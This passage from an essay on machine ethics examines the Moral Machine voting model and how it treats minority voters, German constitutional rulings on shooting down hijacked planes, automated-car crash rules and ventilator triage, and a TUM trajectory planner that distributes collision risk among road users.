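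Their program describes each possible outcome by 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, one is the total number of characters, and the other two record whether they are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. The program then learns a separate set of 23 weights for each of 1,303,778 voters, as they call the website's users, from about 18.3 million choices. If *x* is an outcome and *β*ᵢ is the set of weights for voter *i*, the voter's score for the outcome is

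*s*ᵢ(*x*) = *β*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *β*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ᵢ₂₃*x*₂₃,

and the probability that this voter prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is Φ(*s*ᵢ(*x*) − *s*ᵢ(*z*)). Φ is an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. It equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as *x* pulls ahead. This is preference learning of the kind used for pairs of patients, with a slightly different curve.

A car with failed brakes doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models, so the program averages the voters' weights in advance into a single set of 23 numbers. In an emergency, it uses these average weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

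This may not look much like voting, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Suppose a large electorate ranked the options in the way the averaged model predicts, with some random variation. One could count their votes by plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, or by a Borda count, which awards points for each place in the ranking. Different voting rules often produce different winners from the same ballots. But here the option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any rule that meets three conditions:

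- it ignores who cast which vote;
- it treats all the options alike;
- moving an option up in people's rankings never hurts it.

Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The proof relies on a fact about the averaged model. If option *a* has a higher score than *b*, then any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that let *b* win and *a* lose would therefore break one of the conditions.

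The designers thus don't have to choose between voting rules. However, the theorem is about the imaginary electorate that the averaged model generates, and it doesn't show that this electorate would choose what the original voters would.

The designers tested that separately. They sampled rankings from the individual voters' models, ran a Borda count on them and compared the winner with the averaged model's choice. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent of the time when there were ten. These figures measure how little is lost by averaging, not whether the choices were right. They also don't measure how closely the program would match a real vote, since both the Borda winner and the averaged model's choice came from models of the voters.

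Those models may be poor because each voter made only about 14 choices on average. In a simulation with invented voters, whose true weights the researchers knew, models learned from 30 choices per voter produced the correct group winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention later methods that improve the estimates by assuming that voters resemble one another.

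They also prove that the program is stable, meaning that removing a losing option never changes which option wins. The drawback is that the program can't represent a voter who accepts Voorhoeve's limited aggregation.

### Fifty-five voters against forty-five

Averaging can leave some voters without any influence. Suppose there are 100 voters and only two features matter: whether the car spares the pedestrians, and whether it stays on course. Fifty-five voters give these features weights of 2 and 1. The other 45 have exactly the opposite priorities, with weights of −2 and −1. The averages are

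0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−2) = 0.2 and 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.1.

These are the majority's weights divided by ten, and that division never changes which option scores highest. If the car can swerve to spare the pedestrians or stay on course to spare the passengers, swerving scores 0.2 and staying scores 0.1, so it swerves, as the 55 want. The 45 will lose every other dispute too.

The same 45 per cent of voters would lose every time, and the program's output would not show that they disagreed. A separate majority vote on each dilemma would have the same result, but this differs from most democracies, where people who lose one vote can hope to win another.

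The example also depends on both groups holding their views with equal strength. If the 45 have weights of −4 and −2, the averages become −0.7 and −0.35, and the minority wins every time. In this model, larger weights mean that a voter's choices are more predictable, not that the voter cares more. A voter who mechanically applies one rule can therefore count for more than a voter who hesitates. A direct vote wouldn't have this effect, at least when the options are far enough apart that nearly everyone votes with their own group.

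Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens when the groups agree about some cases. They give everyone's weights the same overall strength and treat each group's weights as an arrow. Two groups whose arrows are at an angle of 90 degrees disagree about half of all cases, and at 180 degrees they disagree about everything. This assumes that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and the angle between the groups is *θ*, the average lies at an angle *φ* from the majority, where

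tan *φ* = α sin *θ* / (1 − α + α cos *θ*).

The minority then wins *φ*/*θ* of the disputed cases. This gives the following shares:

| Angle between the groups | Won by a 20% minority | Won by a 45% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 16% | 44% |
| 150° | 6% | 36% |
| 170° | 2% | 21% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

So the minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worse the more it disagrees with the majority. The Moral Machine data suggest that most people agree on some questions, including whether to save more lives, so the 180-degree case is extreme. Feffer and colleagues also assume that everyone within a group agrees, though they argue that the problem remains when members disagree.

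All these shares depend on people answering honestly. A minority that wants more influence could exaggerate its views, but the majority can always exaggerate in the other direction, by just enough to bring the average back to what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable point, at which neither could do better by changing only its own answers, the majority wins every disputed case. The share of a 45 per cent minority at 90 degrees would fall from 44 per cent to zero. When the groups are exactly opposed, as in the worked example, no stable point exists. People clicking through an online game had little reason to answer strategically, but voters might if they knew their answers would control real cars.

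If each weight is set to the voters' median instead of their average, no individual can gain by lying. But with two groups like these, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. A manufacturer could instead draw one voter at random and use that person's weights. Then nobody gains by lying, and the minority gets its way with a probability equal to its share. This "randomized dictatorship" resembles the weighted lottery for the scarce drug, and people similarly object that it leaves too much to chance when the decision is so important. If the manufacturer draws one voter for its whole fleet, the minority has a 45 per cent chance of winning every dispute and otherwise wins none. Drawing again for each dilemma would spread the wins more evenly, but the car might then treat two identical crashes differently.

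Feffer and colleagues call for ways for people to discuss their conflicting values, and they don't think a better formula will solve the problem.

A voting system can be fair to voters but unfair to the people in the road. If 45 per cent of voters wanted cars to run over homeless people first, giving those voters 45 per cent of the decisions would still be unfair to homeless people.

### The missing third button

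Moral Machine users could save one group or the other, but could not tell the car to ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people appear to favour unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain one question about each factor. About half had to choose between two groups and gave answers much like those of the Moral Machine users. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. In the question about men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80 per cent also chose equal treatment for children and the elderly.

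The Moral Machine researchers replied in the same issue of *Nature* that the wording made equal treatment attractive. Only the first two options mentioned killing, though the third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

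The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most of these users still favoured the young, but the most common position for sex and fitness was the midpoint. People had spared executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but when using the sliders they said that social status shouldn't count. However, each slider started at a preference estimated from the user's earlier answers, which may have influenced where they left it.

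People preferred to save more lives under both methods. The question about numbers was the only one of Bigman and Gray's on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. However, "treat equally" is harder to interpret here than it is for age, where it clearly means ignoring age. In a choice between saving one person and saving five, Taurek would treat all six equally by tossing a coin, while Parfit would do so by counting each person once and saving the five. Someone who chose to save more people may have thought that this was equal treatment.

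A second objection is that the participants selected themselves. Awad and colleagues accept this and describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. They reply that a representative survey of this size would have been nearly impossible, and that the differences between countries match what other surveys have found about culture. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results are also reassuring, because they came from samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. But these points don't help the voting system much, because a plain average over users depends heavily on where the website was popular. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

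The dilemmas also left out risk. Users knew for certain who would die and who was a doctor, though in real driving neither would be certain. The researchers say they needed this simplification to keep the project manageable.

### What a preference can justify

Awad and colleagues are fairly modest about the purpose of their data. They wanted to start a public conversation and to tell manufacturers and policymakers what people expect. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on the right rules, those rules would be useless if the public disliked them enough to refuse to use the cars. But they also write that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as the final word even on what those preferences are. In the supplement, they add that they don't endorse valuing some people above others, and in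 an earlier version of the article, they hope that governments will organise public consultations.

This is mainly an argument about acceptance. A government could use the data to anticipate anger over a rule and still adopt it. In 2017, before the results came out, Germany's ethics commission proposed prohibiting distinctions based on age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they don't say that policymakers must give children priority instead. They do, however, look forward to a community deciding what it believes is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which goes further than taking note of public opinion.

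*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, although he, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote the proposal for a voting system that would use its data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose, writing that the website was meant to help understand how people decide and that their own work began when they realised it could do more. They also admit that using gender and profession to determine who lives may be contentious.

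Even if every problem with the sample and the buttons were solved, a survey finding that 90 per cent of people would save the five would show only what people would do, not whether it is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this point about another model built from Moral Machine answers, which estimated the "utility" people assign to saving different characters. Utilitarians use "utility" to mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The model's utility measures only what people prefer, so maximising it isn't what utilitarians recommend.

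One reply is that combining many judgements may remove individual mistakes, a suggestion Noothigattu and colleagues quote from earlier work. In a famous example from 1907, Francis Galton found that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects the comparison because an ox can be weighed, but no measurement can show whether a moral judgement is right. It gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those people's judgements could inherit the prejudice, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

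Shared errors may be a bigger problem than the lack of a scale. An average could be close to the moral truth even if nobody could check it, but averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. If every visitor to the fair had guessed 100 pounds too high, the average would have been 100 pounds too high as well. The preference for executives over homeless people looks like a shared error, and the users themselves rejected it when they reached the sliders.

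Philosophers can't dismiss popular judgements altogether, because they rely on them too. Foot and Thomson both began with what most people think about their cases. But they then asked what could explain those judgements, and Thomson eventually decided that the common view of the switch was mistaken. The voting system has no step for explaining the judgements it collects or rejecting them. If David asks why he should die, it can only report how many people would let him die. David probably knew already that most people would save the five. Taurek knew it too, and he asked them for a reason.

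The 55 might instead argue to David that a fair vote can bind those who lose it even when the result is wrong. Whether a vote does so depends on who could vote and what they were voting on. Moral Machine users were answering questions on a research website, and nobody had authorized them to decide how cars should behave.

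## German law on weighing lives in the air, on the road and in intensive care

The Moral Machine's users had no standing to decide how cars should behave, but a parliament might. Germany has passed laws on whose lives the air force, automated cars and intensive care doctors may put first. The Federal Constitutional Court, which can void statutes that conflict with the constitution (the Basic Law), struck down the air force rule in 2006 and the rule for doctors in 2025. The rule for cars dates from 2021 and leaves open whether a car may take the number of lives into account.

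### The passengers on a hijacked plane

In January 2003, an armed man took over a light aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting a phone call he had demanded. With this and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances suggested that someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, and only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order to shoot.

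On numbers alone, this case is easier than Foot's drug. Suppose there are 100 innocent people on the plane and 1,000 in the tower it is heading for, and the air force can shoot the plane down over empty fields. A program built to minimise deaths would shoot, because 100 people would die instead of 1,100. The passengers die either way, so they lose only a few minutes of life if the plane is shot down, whereas David loses all the years the drug would have given him.

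Six people who often flew, including four lawyers and a flight captain, challenged the section, and they won. The reasoning in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) goes roughly like this:

1. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but no statute may violate human dignity.
2. Respect for dignity means that the state may not treat a person as a mere object.
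3. The passengers and crew can't escape or affect what happens. By shooting them down, the state kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they live.
4. The state therefore treats them as objects, so parliament can't authorise the shooting when innocent people are on board.

None of these steps involves numbers, and the court did not specify a number of people on the ground that would change its answer. The ruling thus makes a moral constraint legally binding.

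Defenders of the section argued that people who board a plane accept that the state may shoot it down if hijackers turn it into a weapon. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also argued that the passengers are doomed anyway, but the court answered that the constitution protects a life equally however long it has left. The court also rejected the argument that the passengers have become part of the weapon, because this too treats them as things.

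The most serious reply was that the state also has a duty to protect the people in the tower. The court agreed, but said that the state has wide discretion over how to protect people and may use only constitutional means. The duty not to kill is much less flexible, as Foot also thought.

The third step is open to question. The air force doesn't need the passengers, since shooting down the plane would work just as well if it were empty. If using people means needing them to be there, as in the usual contrast between Thomson's surgeon and her bystander, then the passengers are more like the man on the side track. The court seems to have meant more broadly that the state treats people as objects when it disposes of their lives as if they had no claim of their own. That may be a sound account of dignity, but it doesn't follow from the word "means" alone.

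The court also had a practical objection, that officials might well shoot too early. A pilots' association told it that interceptors can't get very close to a suspicious plane, so beliefs about a hijacker's aims usually remain guesswork until the end. Better sensors or a better forecasting program could reduce this problem, but they wouldn't remove the objection based on dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), calls it "absolutely inconceivable" for a statute to authorise the intentional killing of people in such a helpless situation.

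### What the 2006 ruling left open

Shooting down a plane that carries only attackers is compatible with their dignity, because they caused the danger and can end it at any time by giving up. Falling debris could still kill people on the ground. The court said that officials have to take this risk into account in each case, but that it didn't make the section invalid. By contrast, the court completely ruled out shooting down a plane with innocent passengers on board, because they would almost certainly die.

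The court decided that parliament couldn't make the shooting lawful in advance, but not whether a minister who gave the order anyway, or a pilot who obeyed it, would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether people might ever have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state itself, since the Act dealt with a different kind of danger. The ruling concerned the use of the armed forces outside war.

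The section also failed for reasons unrelated to dignity. It relied on the federation's power to send the armed forces to help the states with disasters, which the court held did not cover the use of military weapons. For disasters affecting more than one state, the constitution also requires a decision by the whole federal government, but under the Act a single minister would usually have decided. The court therefore voided the entire section, including the part about planes with only attackers on board, which it had found acceptable in substance.

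### A rule for unavoidable crashes

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed on 20 rules. Most concern matters such as data, liability and handing control back to the driver. Under rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, and under rule 7, human life takes priority over animals and property.

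Even rule 7 was harder to write than it looks, because hitting a road tanker counts as damage to property but could cause an oil spill that injures people. The members noticed this but adopted the rule anyway, because it would prevent the most harm in most cases and engineers could build it.

Rule 9 deals with crashes in which the car can't avoid hurting someone. It has four parts:

- the car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental condition;
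- nobody may offset victims against one another;
- engineers may perhaps program cars, in general terms, so that fewer people get hurt;
- people who help create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

The first part rules out most of the preferences the Moral Machine measured, including the strong preference for sparing the young. The second and third parts are harder to reconcile, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes make a car hit one person instead of five, which looks very much like offsetting victims.

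The Commission's answer depends on when the decision is made. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in a crash, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest at that point, including that of the people it later kills. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which reduces the risk for all but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. They thought such programming could be compatible with dignity. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several, and they described any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong.

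### Whether the parts of the rule fit together

The Commission's argument is attractive because road users who don't know whether they will be the one or among the five are all safer if the car always hits the smaller group. Foot's six patients are in the same position before anyone knows who will need the full dose.

When a car must hit either one person or several, a woman who always cycles to work alone will always be the one. If the car would otherwise ignore numbers and hit each side half the time, programming it to save the most people raises her chance of dying in such a crash from 1/2 to 1. Taurek's southern islanders had the same reason not to agree to a policy of saving the most people. The Commission required that the program reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", a condition that real traffic will rarely meet exactly. If the program also prevents many crashes,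 the cyclist may still be safer than she is among human drivers. But she could ask for a car that prevents those crashes without counting people in the rest.

The Commission said that its case differed from that of the hijacked plane because the victims are still unknown when engineers write the program. But when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane. The six people who challenged the Act were only possible victims, and many frequent flyers also work in tall buildings, where the Act might have saved them. The court still refused to infer that passengers had consented. If writing the rule before the victims are known were enough to justify it, the state could get around the 2006 ruling by having a program give the order to shoot.

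The Commission might reply that the Act put the burden on passengers alone, while road users constantly change places. That difference is real, but it depends on risk falling equally for everyone, and the cyclist's case shows how easily that condition fails.

There are at least three ways to make the rule consistent. One is to read the third part narrowly, so that engineers may program the car to slow down early and keep its distance, but not to choose a smaller group to hit. The federal government came close to this reading in its response to the report (Bundesregierung, 2017). It treated the bans on distinguishing people by personal features and on offsetting, along with the protection of uninvolved people, as strict conditions, and said that programming to reduce injuries could be defensible only if it met them.

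Another approach is to separate people who are already in danger from people who are not. If a car's brakes fail and it will hit either one pedestrian or five in the road ahead, the choice is much the same as the one facing the driver of Foot's runaway tram. The Commission thought it could be reasonable in such cases to choose the course that kills the fewest people. But if the one person is on the pavement and in no danger until the car swerves, the car would have to stay on the road. This is probably the most plausible version of the rule, but the Commission's members couldn't agree on it and asked for further research.

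A third way is to call the program permissible even though some of its results are wrongs. The Commission used this idea when it discussed liability. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise the risk. The analogy is weaker for a car that swerves into one person to avoid five because, unlike the faulty airbag, the car has done what its engineers intended.

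Rule 8 suggests why a program may need stricter rules than a driver. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may afterwards decide that she wasn't to blame. The court can do this because it is judging one frightened person who had a second to react. Engineers have months to write instructions for thousands of cars. In this respect, they are more like the parliament that passed the Aviation Security Act than like a pilot who might have fired without authorisation. The 2006 ruling held that parliament could not authorise the shot, but left open how the law should treat the pilot.

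### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The government promised in 2017 to make the principles for unavoidable crashes binding. It listed three: avoid such situations as far as possible, prevent injury to people before damage to property, and don't rank people by personal features. The government included the ban on offsetting victims in its summary of the Commission's report but not in this list.

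Parliament passed the Act on Autonomous Driving in May 2021, and it took effect that July. The Act created the basic conditions for autonomous driving on public roads, according to a Deutscher Bundestag paper on the regulation that followed. Section 1e, which the Act added to the Road Traffic Act, requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must take their importance into account, with human life at the top. If it can't avoid endangering either one human life or another, it must provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

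The section therefore forbids a car to prefer a child to a pensioner or an executive to a homeless person, whatever a survey finds. But the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it, and the section contains no ban on offsetting victims. A manufacturer could argue that a duty to reduce harm favours hitting one person rather than five. A lawyer for the one person could answer that a statute has to be read in line with the constitution, and cite the 2006 ruling. It isn't clear from the section's wording which argument is right. Some engineers have tried to avoid the question by having the car spread risk among the people around it long before a crash.

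### Who gets the ventilator

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany had no statute telling doctors whom to treat if intensive care ran out. Medical societies had published recommendations based partly on the chance of survival. Several people with disabilities complained to the Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected, since doctors might assume that a disabled patient was less likely to recover.

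The court agreed in December 2021. It told the legislature to pass suitable rules without delay, according to CBP's *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024), a submission from a Caritas association for disability services. The court accepted that doctors could go by a patient's current and short-term chance of surviving, but it worried that stereotypes might affect their estimates.

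Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect in December 2022. The Library of Congress' *Germany* describes its main provisions. When an infectious disease had helped cause a shortage of intensive care, doctors could allocate it only by patients' current and short-term chance of survival. They couldn't consider disability, age or frailty, or take a bed or ventilator from one patient to give it to another. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. A program could therefore have advised the doctors but not made the decision for them.

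The section did not tell doctors to save as many people as possible. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for three weeks, while three others, arriving a week apart, would need it for one week each. All four have a 60 per cent chance of surviving with it and none without it. Treating the first patient saves 0.6 people on average, and treating the other three saves 1.8. The case is close to Foot's drug example, but the four patients are tied if only each patient's chance of survival counts.

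The ban on withdrawing treatment could lead to more deaths on average. If a patient with a 20 per cent chance of survival is on the last ventilator when another arrives with an 80 per cent chance, moving it would raise the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.8, but Section 5c prohibited this. Supporters of the ban think that taking a ventilator from someone who depends on it wrongs that person, and is not merely a failure to help. Opponents can reply that whichever patient goes without it would die of the same disease, and that arriving a day earlier is a poor reason to save one patient over the other.

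Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c because they thought it restricted their professional freedom too much. The court decided in their favour on 23 September 2025 and published the decision on 4 November. It held that the constitutional right to practise an occupation includes a doctor's freedom to choose a treatment, and that section 5c interfered with this right. Only a valid statute can justify such interference. The sixteen states make the law unless the Basic Law gives that power to the federation, and the court found no federal power that covered triage. Two of the eight judges dissented.

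The federation has the power to fight infectious diseases, but the court distinguished fighting a pandemic from coping with its consequences, which included allocating ventilators. It therefore held section 5c void without needing to decide whether its contents were constitutional. The federal and state commissioners for disabled people stressed this in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), and called on the states to agree immediately on uniform rules.

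### What the states have done since

In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), Catrin Wahlen, a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government what it was planning. The government answered on 16 December 2025 that the states now had the power to legislate and that all sixteen should have the same rules. Whether and how they would act together was still under discussion. Wahlen had also asked for a timetable and interim guidelines. The government gave no dates and said Berlin had no triage situation at the time.

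The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat), an alliance of disability organisations, warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (November 2025) that a patient's protection might come to depend on where they live. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (22 April 2026) still called on the states to act.

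The council wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment and to go further than section 5c in one respect. If several patients each have a real chance of surviving intensive care, it thinks doctors shouldn't compare those chances, because doing so invites discrimination. It doesn't say how doctors should choose instead. It also opposes sorting patients with standard frailty scales and wants an individual judgement in every case. A program that predicts survival from the records of similar patients would have difficulty meeting that demand.

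Some doctors drew the opposite lesson from the decision. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed it on the grounds that no law can ever regulate triage. But the court didn't say that. Its 2021 order still obliges legislators to protect disabled patients, and the 2025 decision only changed which legislators must do so. The council argues that preventing discrimination is not a medical skill and that lawmakers can't leave it to doctors.

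### A rule that failed because of who made it

Suppose a hospital had bought a triage program that followed section 5c exactly. In October 2025, a doctor who accepted its ranking could have told a patient's family that federal law required the choice. A month later she couldn't have said so, even with the same program, patients and forecasts, because the court had voided the section. The ruling was retroactive, so her October statement was wrong too. Testing the program would not have revealed the problem, which was who had written the rule.

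In the terms used for Foot's drug, the content of section 5c may have been correct, but parliament wasn't entitled to impose it. The states could remove this objection by passing the same text. They couldn't rescue the rule on hijacked planes that way, because it also violated dignity, and no legislature may authorise that. Legal competence is therefore necessary for a legitimate rule in Germany, but not sufficient.

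The ruling is more than a quirk of German federalism, though it is hard to believe that the right way to allocate a ventilator depends on whether the federal parliament or sixteen state parliaments wrote the rule. The court didn't claim that it does. Doctors and disabled people disagree about triage, and neither group is likely to persuade the other before the next pandemic. In the meantime they need a way to decide whose rule applies, and a constitution provides one that doesn't require them to agree about ventilators first.

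Since the decision, Germany has had a duty to protect disabled patients in triage but no federal rule that does so. The law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) notes that section 5c no longer binds doctors and warns of consequences for their criminal liability. A doctor can still treat the patient with the best chance of survival, but this is her own judgement, and she may have to defend it. A software company that offered to fill the gap would be in a weaker position than parliament was, because parliament was elected.

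### What people would choose instead

In August 2023, Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, surveyed 1,998 people in Europe and North America. They asked each of them to imagine sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients, both of whom would almost certainly die without it. Each person judged ten pairs of patients who varied at random in eight features, and in the last five pairs they could also choose a lottery. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much it changed a patient's probability of getting the ventilator when there was no lottery. Several of these features were also covered by section 5c:

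| Feature | Under section 5c | Effect in the survey, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival, not 20% | The only criterion | +29.9 |
| Aged 75, not 25 | Excluded | −28.3 |
| Has a disability | Excluded | −1, not statistically significant |
| Already on the ventilator | Doctors may not withdraw it | None |
| Has children | Not a criterion | +9.4 |

The public and parliament agreed about survival and disability, but not about age. If a 75-year-old had an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a 25-year-old had a 50 per cent chance, Section 5c would have given the ventilator to the older patient. A program that added up the survey's effects would give it to the younger one, because the better chance of survival adds only 11.3 points (29.9 − 18.6) and being 75 subtracts 28.3.

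People also disliked lotteries. When asked to rate the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6, they gave drawing lots an average of 2.4, the lowest score, and treating those most likely to survive an average of 5.0. But when they could choose a lottery to decide between two patients, they did so for about a fifth of the pairs, and 61.6 per cent of them did so at least once. Perhaps they wanted a lottery only when the two patients seemed about equally deserving.

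The survey's result for disability is only partly reassuring, because disability and the chance of survival varied independently in it, so people could ignore disability while giving great weight to survival. In a real ward, some disabilities do lower a patient's chance of surviving, as Keßler and Krumpal point out. A program that ranks patients by their chance of survival could therefore put many disabled patients lower on the list, even without data on their disabilities. If it also overestimated how much a disability lowers that chance, it would make the mistake that worried the court in 2021.

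The participants came from an online panel, answered in English and had no real patients in front of them, so the figures are weak evidence of what Germans in particular would accept. Still, it is striking that participants showed no preference for patients already on the ventilator, because section 5c would have decided those cases entirely on that basis. Some participants may not have realised that choosing the other patient meant switching off someone's machine. If they did realise it, they rejected the ban that disability groups most want to keep. The Constitutional Court hasn't ruled on whether that ban is constitutional, so the states will have to decide whether to include it without knowing if it would survive another challenge.

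## A driving program that shares out risk

Some engineers think unavoidable crashes, which the Moral Machine and section 1e deal with, are the wrong place to start. A car spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, where each small change of speed or position puts some people in more danger and others in less. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), presented a program that distributes this danger by an explicit formula in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

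### Do cars face trolley cases?

Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that trolley cases mislead people about how cars work. Unlike Thomson's bystander, who makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow, a car makes a long series of choices from incomplete sensor readings and guesses about what other people will do. Roff expected cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions without seeing the whole situation. She added that a program that learns from experience would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas with the right answers supplied, and that philosophers don't agree on those answers.

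Others want to get rid of the dilemma. Hölzer (2025) argues in *Enter Technico* that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios instead of swerving. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* favors putting cyclists in protected lanes that no car can enter.

These are good reasons not to design a car around the Moral Machine's pictures, but ordinary driving still involves choices about who bears risk. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. If it squeezes past, the cyclist bears more of the risk. If it pulls out wide, the risk shifts to its own passengers and anyone coming the other way. If it stays behind, its passengers lose time. The car faces this choice even when its brakes work, and slowing down is just one of the options it has to compare. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call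 this a "continuous trolley problem" and say that simple rules such as "hitting the brakes" can't avoid it. IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at TUM, also points out that mundane decisions about braking and distance expose some road users to more risk than others.

The critics accept much of this. Hölzer warns that a system with fewer crashes overall could still shift danger from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. Roff thinks it is absurd to give a car moral obligations, but not absurd to question the engineers who choose its objectives and decide which objectives take priority when they conflict.

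### How the planner chooses a path

At each time step, the TUM planner generates many paths that the car could take in the next few moments. It estimates how much risk each path would impose on each road user it has detected, gives each path a penalty score and follows the one with the lowest score.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each other road user's likely route and how far they might stray from it. The planner then uses these predictions to calculate how likely each one is to collide with the car.

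Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model of US crash records. It reflects the chance of a serious injury, so the planner doesn't have to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. The main input is how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, who collide at an angle *α*, the change for A is

Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*).

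If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. Separate S-shaped curves for people inside vehicles and for people without that protection convert each speed change into harm. The calculation also takes account of the point of impact but leaves out age and gender, in line with the German rules.

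The probability and severity of a collision vary along a path, so the planner takes the highest product of the two at any moment as the path's risk for that person. It then rejects any path that exceeds a cap, the maximum acceptable risk, unless every available path exceeds it or those within the cap fail for some other reason. In Geisslinger and colleagues' example, overtaking a cyclist is too risky, so the car stays behind.

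Among acceptable paths, the planner adds up costs for risk, discomfort and lost time. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk. The risk cost is

*w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^*γ* − *w*₁ × responsibility discount,

where the *w*s are weights that somebody has to choose.

The average is the total risk divided by the number of road users, and minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula. Inequality is the average difference in risk across all pairs of road users. The inequality term penalises a path that keeps the total risk low by putting one person in much more danger than the rest.

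The third term is meant to protect the worst off, an idea that Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. It measures the most severe injury that anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian at speed therefore counts as much as a one-in-ten chance. To limit this effect, the planner raises the harm, a number between 0 and 1, to a power *γ* of at least 1. If *γ* is 2, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

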